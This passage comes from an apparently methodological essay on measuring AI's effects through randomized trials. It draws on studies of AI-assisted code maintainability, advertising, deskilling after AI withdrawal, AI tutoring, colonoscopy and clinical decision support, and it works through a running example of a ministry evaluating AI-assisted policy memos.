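Software suits this design because developers constantly change code that somebody else wrote. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 developers added a search filter to a small recipe website, about half of them with AI assistants. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another filter without AI.

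The median time for the second task was 136 minutes for developers who started from AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others. Times varied so much that this difference could easily be chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Average code quality, measured automatically, was 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10, which was also not a significant difference. A further analysis suggested that the final code was slightly better when the first developer was a habitual AI user.

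These results are stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers wanted 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. About half of all participants also took breaks, so the researchers had to rely on many participants' own estimates of their working time.

Random assignment in the second phase could not make up for its absence in the first, when developers who regularly used AI and liked it worked with it and the others worked without it. The AI group included more Java beginners. One analysis adjusted for self-reported skill, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Borg and colleagues let developers follow their preferences to reduce the risk of cheating. In METR's later study, some developers refused to work without AI, which suggests that a randomized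 first phase would now be even harder to run.

It is less clear how well the second phase was blinded. The developers played consultants hired by a recipe company after an earlier consultancy had delivered poor software. The experiment's plan, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2024), does not mention hiding whether AI had helped to write the code. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing of a video by Dave Farley, one of the researchers, the developers did not know. But they had volunteered for a study advertised as "Software Development with AI Assistants", so they had reason to suspect that AI had been used. Comments in the code were another cue, since 79% of the AI-assisted solutions added them, compared with 54% of the others. The final questionnaire did not ask developers to guess whether AI had helped.

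Only code that passed the tests went on to the second phase, so the experiment can't show whether AI makes unusable code more or less common. The data are also from October 2024 to January 2025, when most participants with AI used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT and hardly anyone used agents that could do a whole task.

### The same question with coding agents

In the closest experiment with agents, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the contents of some functions in real software projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewrites that passed the same tests as the original human code. An agent running on the same model, rather than a human developer, then attempted a further task twice, once starting from the human version and once from the agent's.

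The researchers tried four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, on four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents solved fewer of the further tasks when starting from agent code, with a gap of up to 13.1 percentage points. They did equally well or better in the other four. Some of these comparisons used few tasks, and each agent attempted each task only once from each starting point.

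Whether the agent had changed how the code handled errors or invalid input predicted later trouble better than standard measures of code length and complexity, which mostly failed to predict it. For example, a human's function might stop with an error message when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with a blank. Both versions pass the existing tests, but a later feature may depend on the error message. When a model examined failures after such changes, it could trace only about a fifth of them directly to the change, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

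These results are consistent with the experiment with human developers, which could have missed a moderate effect. Developers working with an assistant may also have corrected problems that an agent working alone would leave in. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found that practices that make code easier for people to maintain seem to help agents too. Agents could therefore be a cheap way to look for problems before paying people to build on the code, but Patel, Hou and colleagues did not test whether people would struggle with the same code.

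### Advertisements shown to the public

An advertisement can go straight to its intended audience, who don't know how it was made. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 participants with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write text, choose pictures and chat, and participants were not told whether their partner was human.

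About 1,200 other people rated the teams' 11,024 advertisements on a scale from 1 to 7. Human-AI teams made 50% more advertisements per person than human pairs did. Their text scored 0.33 points higher and their images 0.13 points lower, and raters said they were about equally likely to click on either kind of team's work. Everyone worked with either an AI or a human partner, so the experiment can't show what AI adds to a single person's work.

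The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they were shown 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in cost per click, the share of views that led to a click, or how long people spent reading the report. The true click rates could still differ by around 5% in either direction.

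That comparison held the raters' scores constant, which removes any advantage human-AI teams gained by writing better text. Removing it hardly matters here, because one extra point for text was associated with a click rate 0.007 percentage points higher. The human-AI teams' lead of 0.33 points for text would therefore add only about 0.002 percentage points to an average click rate of 0.15%. X's software also chose who saw each advertisement, so the results may not apply to advertisements distributed in other ways.

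The field test also checks the raters' judgments. Better-rated text got slightly more clicks, and better-rated images cost less per click. But once Ju and Aral accounted for those two scores, how likely raters said they were to click did not predict real clicks. Researchers who can't run a field test may therefore learn more by asking raters about specific qualities than by asking them to predict their own behaviour.

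### When the outputs are all alike

Advertisements by human-AI teams were also more alike. The researchers used a model to turn each advertisement's text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the numbers for each kind of team and measured how far each text was from its own group's average. On a scale where 0 means a text has the same direction as the average, texts by human-AI teams were 0.094 closer to their average than other teams' texts were to theirs. People who left more of the writing to the AI produced more typical texts, though they chose how much to leave.

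Part of the difference may arise because every human-AI team included the same AI, whereas each human pair consisted of two different people. This is a realistic comparison for an organization that buys one AI system for everyone. Human pairs also left parts of an advertisement blank more often, which may account for some of the difference by making their texts look more varied.

As at Procter & Gamble, scores for individual outputs can't reveal this sameness. Suppose five analysts each propose a way to get more people onto buses, and the ministry can afford to test all five proposals. With AI, all five suggest the same fare cap, which has a 30% chance of working. Without AI, they suggest five different measures, each with a 20% chance. A rater who judged the memos perfectly would prefer every AI-assisted one. But if the five measures succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least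 one works is much higher without AI:

with AI: 30%

without AI: 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%

If the ministry wanted only one proposal, the AI-assisted group would be the better choice. Variety is valuable when somebody will choose among the outputs or try several of them, but it can be a nuisance elsewhere. Borg and colleagues speculate that AI assistants may make code easier to maintain by steering developers towards standard solutions, which are less likely to surprise the next person to work on the code.

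The ministry can measure how similar each arm's memos are without giving up the blinding. Someone who can't tell which arm the memos came from reads them in shuffled order and records each one's main recommendation, using the same wording for equivalent recommendations. Once the arms are revealed, the statistician counts the different recommendations in each. The arms must be the same size for this count, because a larger arm will usually contain more distinct recommendations. Reporting how many memos made the most common recommendation also helps, since an arm of thirty memos could produce ten different recommendations even if twenty of the memos made the same one.

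### Which outputs to follow, and for how long

Following outputs is expensive. The 43 research projects, paid at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, cost about $114,000, while the 181 reviews cost about $9,000. The ministry's exercise would be cheaper but would still take officials 120 hours, compared with 30 hours for two raters to read every memo.

The extra work is easiest to justify when other people will have to build on the output and a reader can't easily tell whether it will work, as with a research proposal, a piece of software or a plan for a new bus network. A routine reply to a letter usually meets neither condition. The size of the decision matters too. Spending 120 hours of officials' time makes little sense if the decision is whether to buy ten licences, but it may be worthwhile before the ministry changes how all its analysts work.

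If sixty memos are too many to follow, the ministry can follow a random sample from each arm. It should not follow only the memos with the highest scores. Some of those scores will be high by luck, and the ministry would never find out whether raters had underrated the others. But if the memos are competing and the ministry will act only on the winner, the top memos from each arm are the relevant ones, as long as the ministry selects them by the same rule.

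AI assistance can create extra work for people outside the study. *AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers* studied open-source projects after the introduction of GitHub Copilot. Less experienced contributors produced more code, but it needed more rework. The projects' core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own coding output fell by 19%. This was not a randomized trial, so other changes may have contributed. Still, a ministry that measured only its analysts' time could miss the hours senior officials spend correcting the analysts' memos.

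The wait should be long enough for someone to use the work in a way that could expose its faults. This may take days for an advertisement, and it took up to three months for a research idea. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI-written files needed fewer changes than human-written ones, and that activity on them declined after the first month. But few changes can also mean that nobody uses the code or understands it well enough to change it. The researchers recommend watching for longer than six months. The ministry should therefore count how often officials use each memo as well as how often they correct it.

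Waiting longer brings diminishing returns. If the ministry finds a fifth of the remaining faults each month, it will have found 49% after three months, 74% after six and 93% after a year. Other influences also accumulate, such as a change of minister or a rise in fuel prices, and the AI system may be out of date before the results arrive. For the memos, the ministry could run the two-hour planning exercise straight away and count corrections after six months. It should set the six-month cutoff before the study begins and use it for both arms, so that nobody can stop counting when the result looks right.

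## Testing what people can still do without the AI

Following a memo into later use still tests work that an analyst and an AI produced together, so it can't show what the analyst could do alone. If the AI writes most of the text, weak and strong analysts may hand in almost the same memo. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) similarly argues that competitive programmers who use AI instead of practising and those who use it to practise better can submit equally good programs but differ greatly in what they have learned. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. The results suggest that supervised contests without AI can distinguish between the two groups.

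The ministry should care how well its analysts work without AI if its AI system sometimes fails, some documents are too confidential to put into it, or analysts need the skill to notice its mistakes. To measure this, the ministry has to test analysts without AI.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it and needing it less

An experienced analyst who lets AI compare every table may get worse at comparing tables. A new analyst who has always had AI may never learn how. People call both of these deskilling, and a single test at the end can't tell them apart. Suppose the ministry tests analysts without AI, gives half of them AI for six months, and tests everyone without AI again:

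| | With AI in between | Without AI in between |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analysts | 70, then 64 | 70, then 70 |
| New analysts | 50, then 50 | 50, then 56 |

In each row, the analysts who had AI finish six points behind those who didn't. But the experienced analysts lost skill they already had, while the new ones missed an improvement that ordinary practice would have given them. Occasional practice without AI might be enough for experienced analysts, but new ones may need to learn the skill before they get the tool.

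*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why so little evidence from outside experiments shows what people can still do without AI. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show whether they learned anything, while controlled studies measure learning in far fewer people.

An analyst may also get worse at something the job no longer requires. Few people mind that they are slower at long division than their grandparents were. The analyst's score would fall just as it would if they had lost a skill they still need, so the ministry has to decide which skills matter before it can interpret the result.

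### How to run a withdrawal test

The ministry can adapt its existing trial. All sixty analysts first write a memo without AI. A computer then randomly picks thirty of them to use the AI for six months, while the others work without it. At the end the ministry withdraws the AI and everyone writes another unaided memo, on a supervised laptop that can't reach a chatbot. Half of each group writes about buses first and housing second, and the other half does the reverse, so that a harder topic doesn't look like a loss of skill. The clerk shuffles the early and late memos together, and raters score them without knowing the date or the group.

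The effect on unaided ability is the difference between the two arms' changes. For the experienced analysts in the table, it is:

(64 − 70) − (70 − 70) = −6

If the analysts without AI had also fallen to 64, the AI would have done no measurable harm. Scores might have dropped because the second memo was harder to write or because everyone was tired of the study.

The ministry's original trial measures how much AI helps while people have it. Here, neither arm uses AI for the memos that raters score, and the arms differ only in how analysts worked over the previous six months. This makes blinding easier because the AI leaves no direct traces, though analysts who have read its prose for months may have picked up some of its phrases.

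A trial of this size could still miss a serious loss. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each analyst's two scores correlate at 0.5, the trial would have a little over a 60% chance of detecting a six-point loss at the usual significance level. The ministry would also have to keep thirty analysts away from AI for six months. METR struggled to keep programmers away from it for single tasks.

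Withdrawing the AI may lower scores even if nobody has lost any skill. An analyst who has worked with it for six months may have forgotten where the statistics are, or may plan the 75 minutes as if a first draft will still take five. The ministry could give everyone a few days of ordinary work without AI before the final test, and test them again a month later. If scores quickly return to 70, the analysts either needed time to readjust to working without AI or relearned the skill easily, and both would be easy to deal with.

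*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) followed the same order with logic puzzles. Participants took a test without AI, went through a phase in which they could request simulated AI help, and then took another test without it. People who requested help did worse on the last test, but people who were struggling may have asked for help more often.

### Mathematics practice with two chatbots

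*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and was designed to give hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A control group had no AI. All three groups then took exams without AI.

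| Compared with the control group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The practice results alone would have suggested that both chatbots were helping students learn. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most of them just asked for the answer, although the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from copying wrong answers. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but students would then be more tempted to copy from it.

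The students were still learning the material, so the lower exam scores mean they learned less, not that they forgot what they knew. Blinding matters less here than for memos because graders can use an answer key. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its students learned no more than those with no AI, even though they did more than twice as well on the practice problems.

### Programmers learning a new library

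Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant while building two features with Trio in 35 minutes. The assistant could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

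The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. Because the study had so few people, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Anthropic, which published an account of the study, suggests that the programmers without AI learned from fixing more of their own errors.

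The researchers also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they worked. Four people who left everything to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code and then asked it to explain the code averaged 86%. The finished programs could look much the same. However, these groups are tiny and people chose how to work, so the explanations may not be what raised the scores.

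Anthropic's account doesn't mention blind scoring. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later or whether they would have caught up on their next project. Since nobody knew Trio at the start, the study tested how well people learned a new skill, and it isn't evidence that experienced programmers forget how to program.

### AI tutors in university courses

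A tutor that makes students practise might improve what they can do alone. Recent trials have had mixed results, partly because they measured different things.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a GPT-4o-based assistant that drew on each course's materials at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university wanted the test before giving the assistant to all 40,000 students. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025. Within the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in sections without it. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level. Students with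 access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

These results don't show that students lost or failed to gain that much ability. Final grades can include homework and participation, so they are not a test of unaided work. The instructors inevitably knew whether their own course had the assistant, and with only 15 of them in each arm, a few strict graders could have shifted the results.

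Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, raises a more basic problem, which is that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. About 40% of those used it just once. If access affected grades only through use, the average effect on a user would have to be roughly:

−0.37 / 0.15 = −2.5 standard deviations

A chatbot that most people barely used seems unlikely to have done so much damage. Access might have affected other students too, for example by making them think that using any chatbot was fine, but the trial can't confirm this. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer instead of giving it, so the trial was hardly a test of tutoring.

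The largest positive result is from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and simulated clients for students to question. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and compared each class's exam results with those from earlier years. The exams did not allow AI, and most were supervised and on paper. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when each student counted equally, and by 0.26 when each class did (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51).

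Li and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies to instructors knowing their own students. That is plausible, but the trial had no group of instructors who received a standard tool, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's design from that of the effort instructors put into rethinking their courses. The instructors also knew when they were using their own inventions, and may have taught with more enthusiasm then.

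Limits on AI access don't always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*) randomly assigned 334 students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or with a tutor they could use at any time. Access to a tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first. The Turkish experiment would suggest the opposite, but students preparing for an exam with a textbook may use a chatbot very differently from students finishing a worksheet.

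The gains may also depend on what the AI replaces. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, to AI tutoring, human tutoring or none, and found equivalent gains from the AI and human tutors. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) gave students a delayed test in a mathematics experiment and found only marginally significant gains, which appeared when AI was part of a system that made students keep practising until they got several answers right in a row. A ministry that wants its AI to train new analysts should therefore test them again some weeks after the training ends.

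### Experienced doctors after AI arrived

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the clinics used the AI on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

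The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational and unblinded, with no random assignment and no comparison group of clinics that never had AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani,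 a professor of clinical AI, points out that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits.

The patients also differed, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Detection fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, which would also happen if their earlier rates had been high partly by luck. In a later reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

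If the fall was real, trials in which the same people alternate between working with and without AI may overstate how much it helps, because using AI on some days could lower their performance on the others. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they didn't, so AI seems to have helped by 2.9 percentage points. But even the rate with AI was lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. The ministry avoids this problem by assigning each analyst to one arm.

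*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a full withdrawal test. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
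|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but this gain did not clearly last. The researchers suggest any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

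This trial was not randomized either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The doctors also knew which phase they were in and estimated polyp sizes themselves. For the less experienced group, the first and last phases were well over a year apart on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

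A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors also learn a lot in three years for reasons other than AI use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

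Even a real fall might reflect a sensible change in what doctors focus on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, call this "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor might put less effort into spotting them and more into inspecting hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with AI turned off.

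### What two employers should conclude

Suppose a withdrawal test finds that analysts' scores rise from 70 to 80 when they have AI, but that their unaided scores fall from 70 to 64 after six months. Analysts who never had AI stay at 70. If *a* is the share of memos for which the AI is available, the average score is:

80*a* + 64(1 − *a*)

This is higher than 70 whenever *a* is above 37.5%. An employer whose AI works 99% of the time would average 79.8, and one whose AI is down for a fifth of the memos would average 76.8, so both should keep the AI if they care only about the average. An employer whose analysts can use AI for only 30% of their memos, perhaps because the rest are confidential, would average 68.8 and be better off without it.

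The employers should differ more in what they do about the lost skill. Suppose analysts could keep their unaided score at 70 by writing a tenth of their memos without AI even when it is working:

| AI available | Average without practice | Average with practice |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of memos | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| 80% of memos | 76.8 | 77.2 |

The employer with reliable AI would lose almost a point by requiring practice, because the analysts would rarely use the skill they were preserving. The employer with frequent outages would gain 0.4 points. No study described here has shown that this much practice would be enough to preserve the skill, so the second employer should test the practice schedule before relying on it.

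A good yearly average can also hide worse work on the days that matter most. If a cyberattack shuts down the AI during a flood, the minister will get memos that score 64 instead of 70. An employer with very reliable AI may therefore still want a few people who practise without it, much as a hospital keeps a backup generator.

Both calculations assume the scores stay at 80 and 64. Unaided ability might keep falling after six months, and the assisted score could fall with it if analysts can no longer catch the AI's mistakes. New analysts who start with the AI may never reach 64 alone. The ministry should therefore repeat the unaided test every year and report results for experienced and new analysts separately.

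## Combining blind scores with a record of the work

Blind scores, follow-ups and unaided tests all measure results. If analysts write worse memos after six months with the AI, the ministry will also want to know how they had been using it. It needs a process record to find out, such as drafts, searches, chat histories or screen recordings. The record can also show who checked the AI's figures and who got lucky without checking. But anyone who opens a chat history sees that AI assisted, so the biases that blinding removed can come back.

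*Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a "Disclosure Trap", in which students fear that declaring AI use will lower their marks even when the rules allow it. Analysts whose work is recorded may have the same fear and use a private chatbot on their phones, which would not appear in the record. The ministry should therefore tell them beforehand who will see the record and when.

### Three ways to combine them

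The first design uses two panels. The output panel scores the memos blind, as before. The process panel reads the records and scores how each analyst worked, for example whether they compared the figures with the source documents. The panels have no contact, and the statistician matches their scores by memo number at the end. The process panel should not see the blind scores, because people judge a decision more kindly when it turned out well.

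Members of the process panel know who had AI, so their scores may include a penalty for using it. The ministry should report those scores separately and never average them with the blind ones. They are most useful for comparing analysts within the AI arm, since the panel knows that all of them had AI. If a record takes 45 minutes to read, two readers need 90 hours for sixty memos, three times as long as the output panel needs. The ministry may have to limit the process panel to a random sample of records from each arm.

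In the second design, one panel does both jobs in a fixed order:

1. Score every memo blind and lock the scores.
2. Guess which memos had AI help.
3. Open the records and score how each analyst worked.
4. Score each memo again, giving a reason for any change.

Raters must finish the first two steps for all sixty memos before they open any record. From the first chat history, they would learn what the study is about and what an AI-assisted memo looks like.

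This design lets a rater discover that nobody checked a paragraph that had earned full marks. But the second scores are hard to interpret. If they are 0.5 points lower than the first in the AI arm and 0.1 points lower in the other arm, the extra 0.4 could come from real faults, dislike of AI or both. The written reasons help because another person can verify "nobody checked the 12% figure" but not "relied too much on the chatbot". The locked scores should remain the main result. A single panel takes about as many hours as two panels but needs fewer experts.

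In the third design, software saves each draft, and a program compares every figure in it with the source documents. The program counts how many wrong figures entered the draft, how many the analyst corrected and how many reached the finished memo. These counts provide real numbers for the introduced-and-caught model. A person checks a sample of the program's results. Writing and testing the program might take two weeks, but running it on another thousand memos would take almost no extra work. The program isn't biased for or against AI, but it counts only what somebody has defined, so it would miss a misleading comparison built from correct figures.

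For most studies, the best combination is probably counts from every memo plus a process panel for a sample of them. The single panel suits a small study whose researchers can't find a second group of experts.

### Giving both arms the same record

If the ministry keeps chat histories from the AI-assisted arm and no record from the other, it will find mistakes mainly in the assisted arm. It needs an equally detailed record of the unassisted analysts' work, including their searches, the documents they opened and every saved draft.

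Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) did much of this in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, a pilot with 24 students. Eight wrote a short essay without AI, eight could ask a chatbot up to three questions, and eight could ask as many as they liked. All wrote in Google Docs, which keeps a revision history. Two researchers used the histories and chat logs to sort each student's activity into writing, editing, structuring and prompting, and they agreed well with each other (κ = 0.71).

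The essays' scores did not differ detectably between groups, but with eight students per group, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The records and a survey were more informative. Six of the eight students with unlimited access began writing on their own before asking the chatbot anything. Only two of those eight would have submitted the essay as independent work, compared with five of the eight with limited access. The graders scored how human each essay sounded in the same rubric as its quality, which is worth avoiding because it may have made them think about AI while judging the writing.

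Even with the same software, the ministry must decide when to count a mistake. Suppose the AI gives an analyst a wrong passenger figure, and the analyst spots it in the chat window and never copies it. An unassisted analyst who misreads a table and notices a second later leaves no record of the mistake. Counting only the first mistake would make the AI arm look more error-prone, so the fair comparison counts errors only once they enter the draft. The ministry can report wrong figures in the AI's answers separately, as information about the tool.

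The process panel can also work from a partly blinded record. A clerk rewrites each record as a list of events in neutral words, such as "obtained a figure", "opened the source table" and "changed the figure", without saying whether the figure came from a chatbot or a search engine. Panel members may still guess that AI was used, especially when four paragraphs appear in one second, but they no longer see it named throughout the record.

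### What the 2026 guidelines ask researchers to record

Four of the 33 guidelines in the *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* concern the record of the work. Guideline 13 recommends using objective evidence, such as activity logs or screen recordings, to check whether people actually used the AI. It also recommends defining compliance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should still be intent-to-treat, but researchers can also use the logs to estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment.

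Under Guideline 15, researchers should measure effort by logging start and finish times, active and idle time, revisions and the number of questions people ask the AI, because people with AI may do better simply by working longer. In the essay pilot, average writing time rose from 22.5 minutes without AI to 30.4 with unlimited access. Under the same guideline, researchers should report results with and without an adjustment for time. The adjusted result needs the same caution as a score adjusted for length.

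Guideline 17 recommends finding out why a result occurred through chat logs, interviews, open-ended surveys and asking people to think aloud as they work. Thinking aloud may change how carefully people work, so the ministry could try it with a few extra analysts whose memos don't count.

Guideline 21 covers harms, including over-reliance and skill loss. Researchers should name possible harms beforehand, measure them in both arms with the same instruments, and report each arm's numbers even if the difference is not significant. They should also check whether more people drop out of one arm than the other. Chat logs can't satisfy the guideline for skill loss, because both arms have to take the same unaided test.

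Recording may make people more careful. An analyst who knows the ministry is saving every draft will probably check more figures than usual, so the share of errors caught in the study may be higher than in an ordinary week.

### Warnings that only half the clinicians could see

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) combined blind ratings with equal records on a large scale. It studied an AI tool used by Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. The tool, built on GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and responds with green, yellow or red. Red warns of a possible safety problem, and the clinician must acknowledge the warning but may ignore it.

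Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", logging the same warnings without showing them. The researchers could compare how often clinicians in each arm did something that would trigger a warning, and how often they corrected it. The study covered 106 clinicians and 39,579 visits (the sum of the two arms; the abstract gives 39,849).

For the blind scores, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They knew the visits took place in Kenyan clinics, but not which arm a visit came from or that the study involved an AI tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). For treatment, that is about one fewer error per 14 visits.

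The logs suggest how this happened. The table shows the approximate share of visits with a red warning by the end of the study.

| | First response red | Still red at the end of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with the tool | 35% | 20% |
| Clinicians without it | 45–50% | 40% |

Clinicians who saw the warnings corrected more problems. They also came to cause fewer, as the share of their visits with a red first response fell from an initial 45%. The physicians' ratings alone could not have separated these two effects.

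The warnings are only a model's opinion, so the researchers checked them against the blind ratings. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. Warnings about diagnostic tests showed no such pattern. Any automatic count needs a check like this before anyone relies on it.

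Penda also showed clinicians with the tool how their rate of unresolved red warnings compared with their colleagues' rates, which gave them a reason to write whatever turned the warning off. By the end, their notes were about 600 characters long, against 490 for clinicians without the tool. The physicians saw only the notes, so they may have mistaken better note-taking for better care. When OpenAI's own models rated the same kind of notes, the drop in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write for a model. The physicians agreed only modestly about what counted as an error (κ between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

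Shadow mode also has an ethical drawback. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which red warnings to examine the heart and lungs more closely were hidden from the clinician. Seeing them might have prevented the lapse. Researchers who log hidden warnings should decide beforehand whether somebody will read them during the study and step in.

### The later trial in the same clinics

A few months later, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured how almost the same tool affected patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians in 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as coming back with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. Two physicians judged each reported event from a summary that hid the trial arm and the AI's advice.

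Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval around that estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a small benefit. Ratings of 2,000 visit records again favoured the tool for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The article describes blinding only for the treatment failures, so the ratings of visit records may be less reliable.

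The same panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They considered the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4%. This strongly suggests that the tool could do more if clinicians used it differently. But the control arm had the tool switched off, with no hidden warnings to review, so nobody knows how often unassisted clinicians made decisions the panel would have called unjustified.

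The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. A ministry could easily find the same pattern, with better memos, many ignored warnings and no visible change in bus services. Better memos would justify buying the tool only if the ministry values them for their own sake or has other evidence that they lead to better policy.

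### What close observation adds in a small study

Some studies are too small for any of these comparisons. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a routine laboratory task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. Five could use an AI system and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet. With groups this small, chance could explain almost any difference in how many people succeeded.

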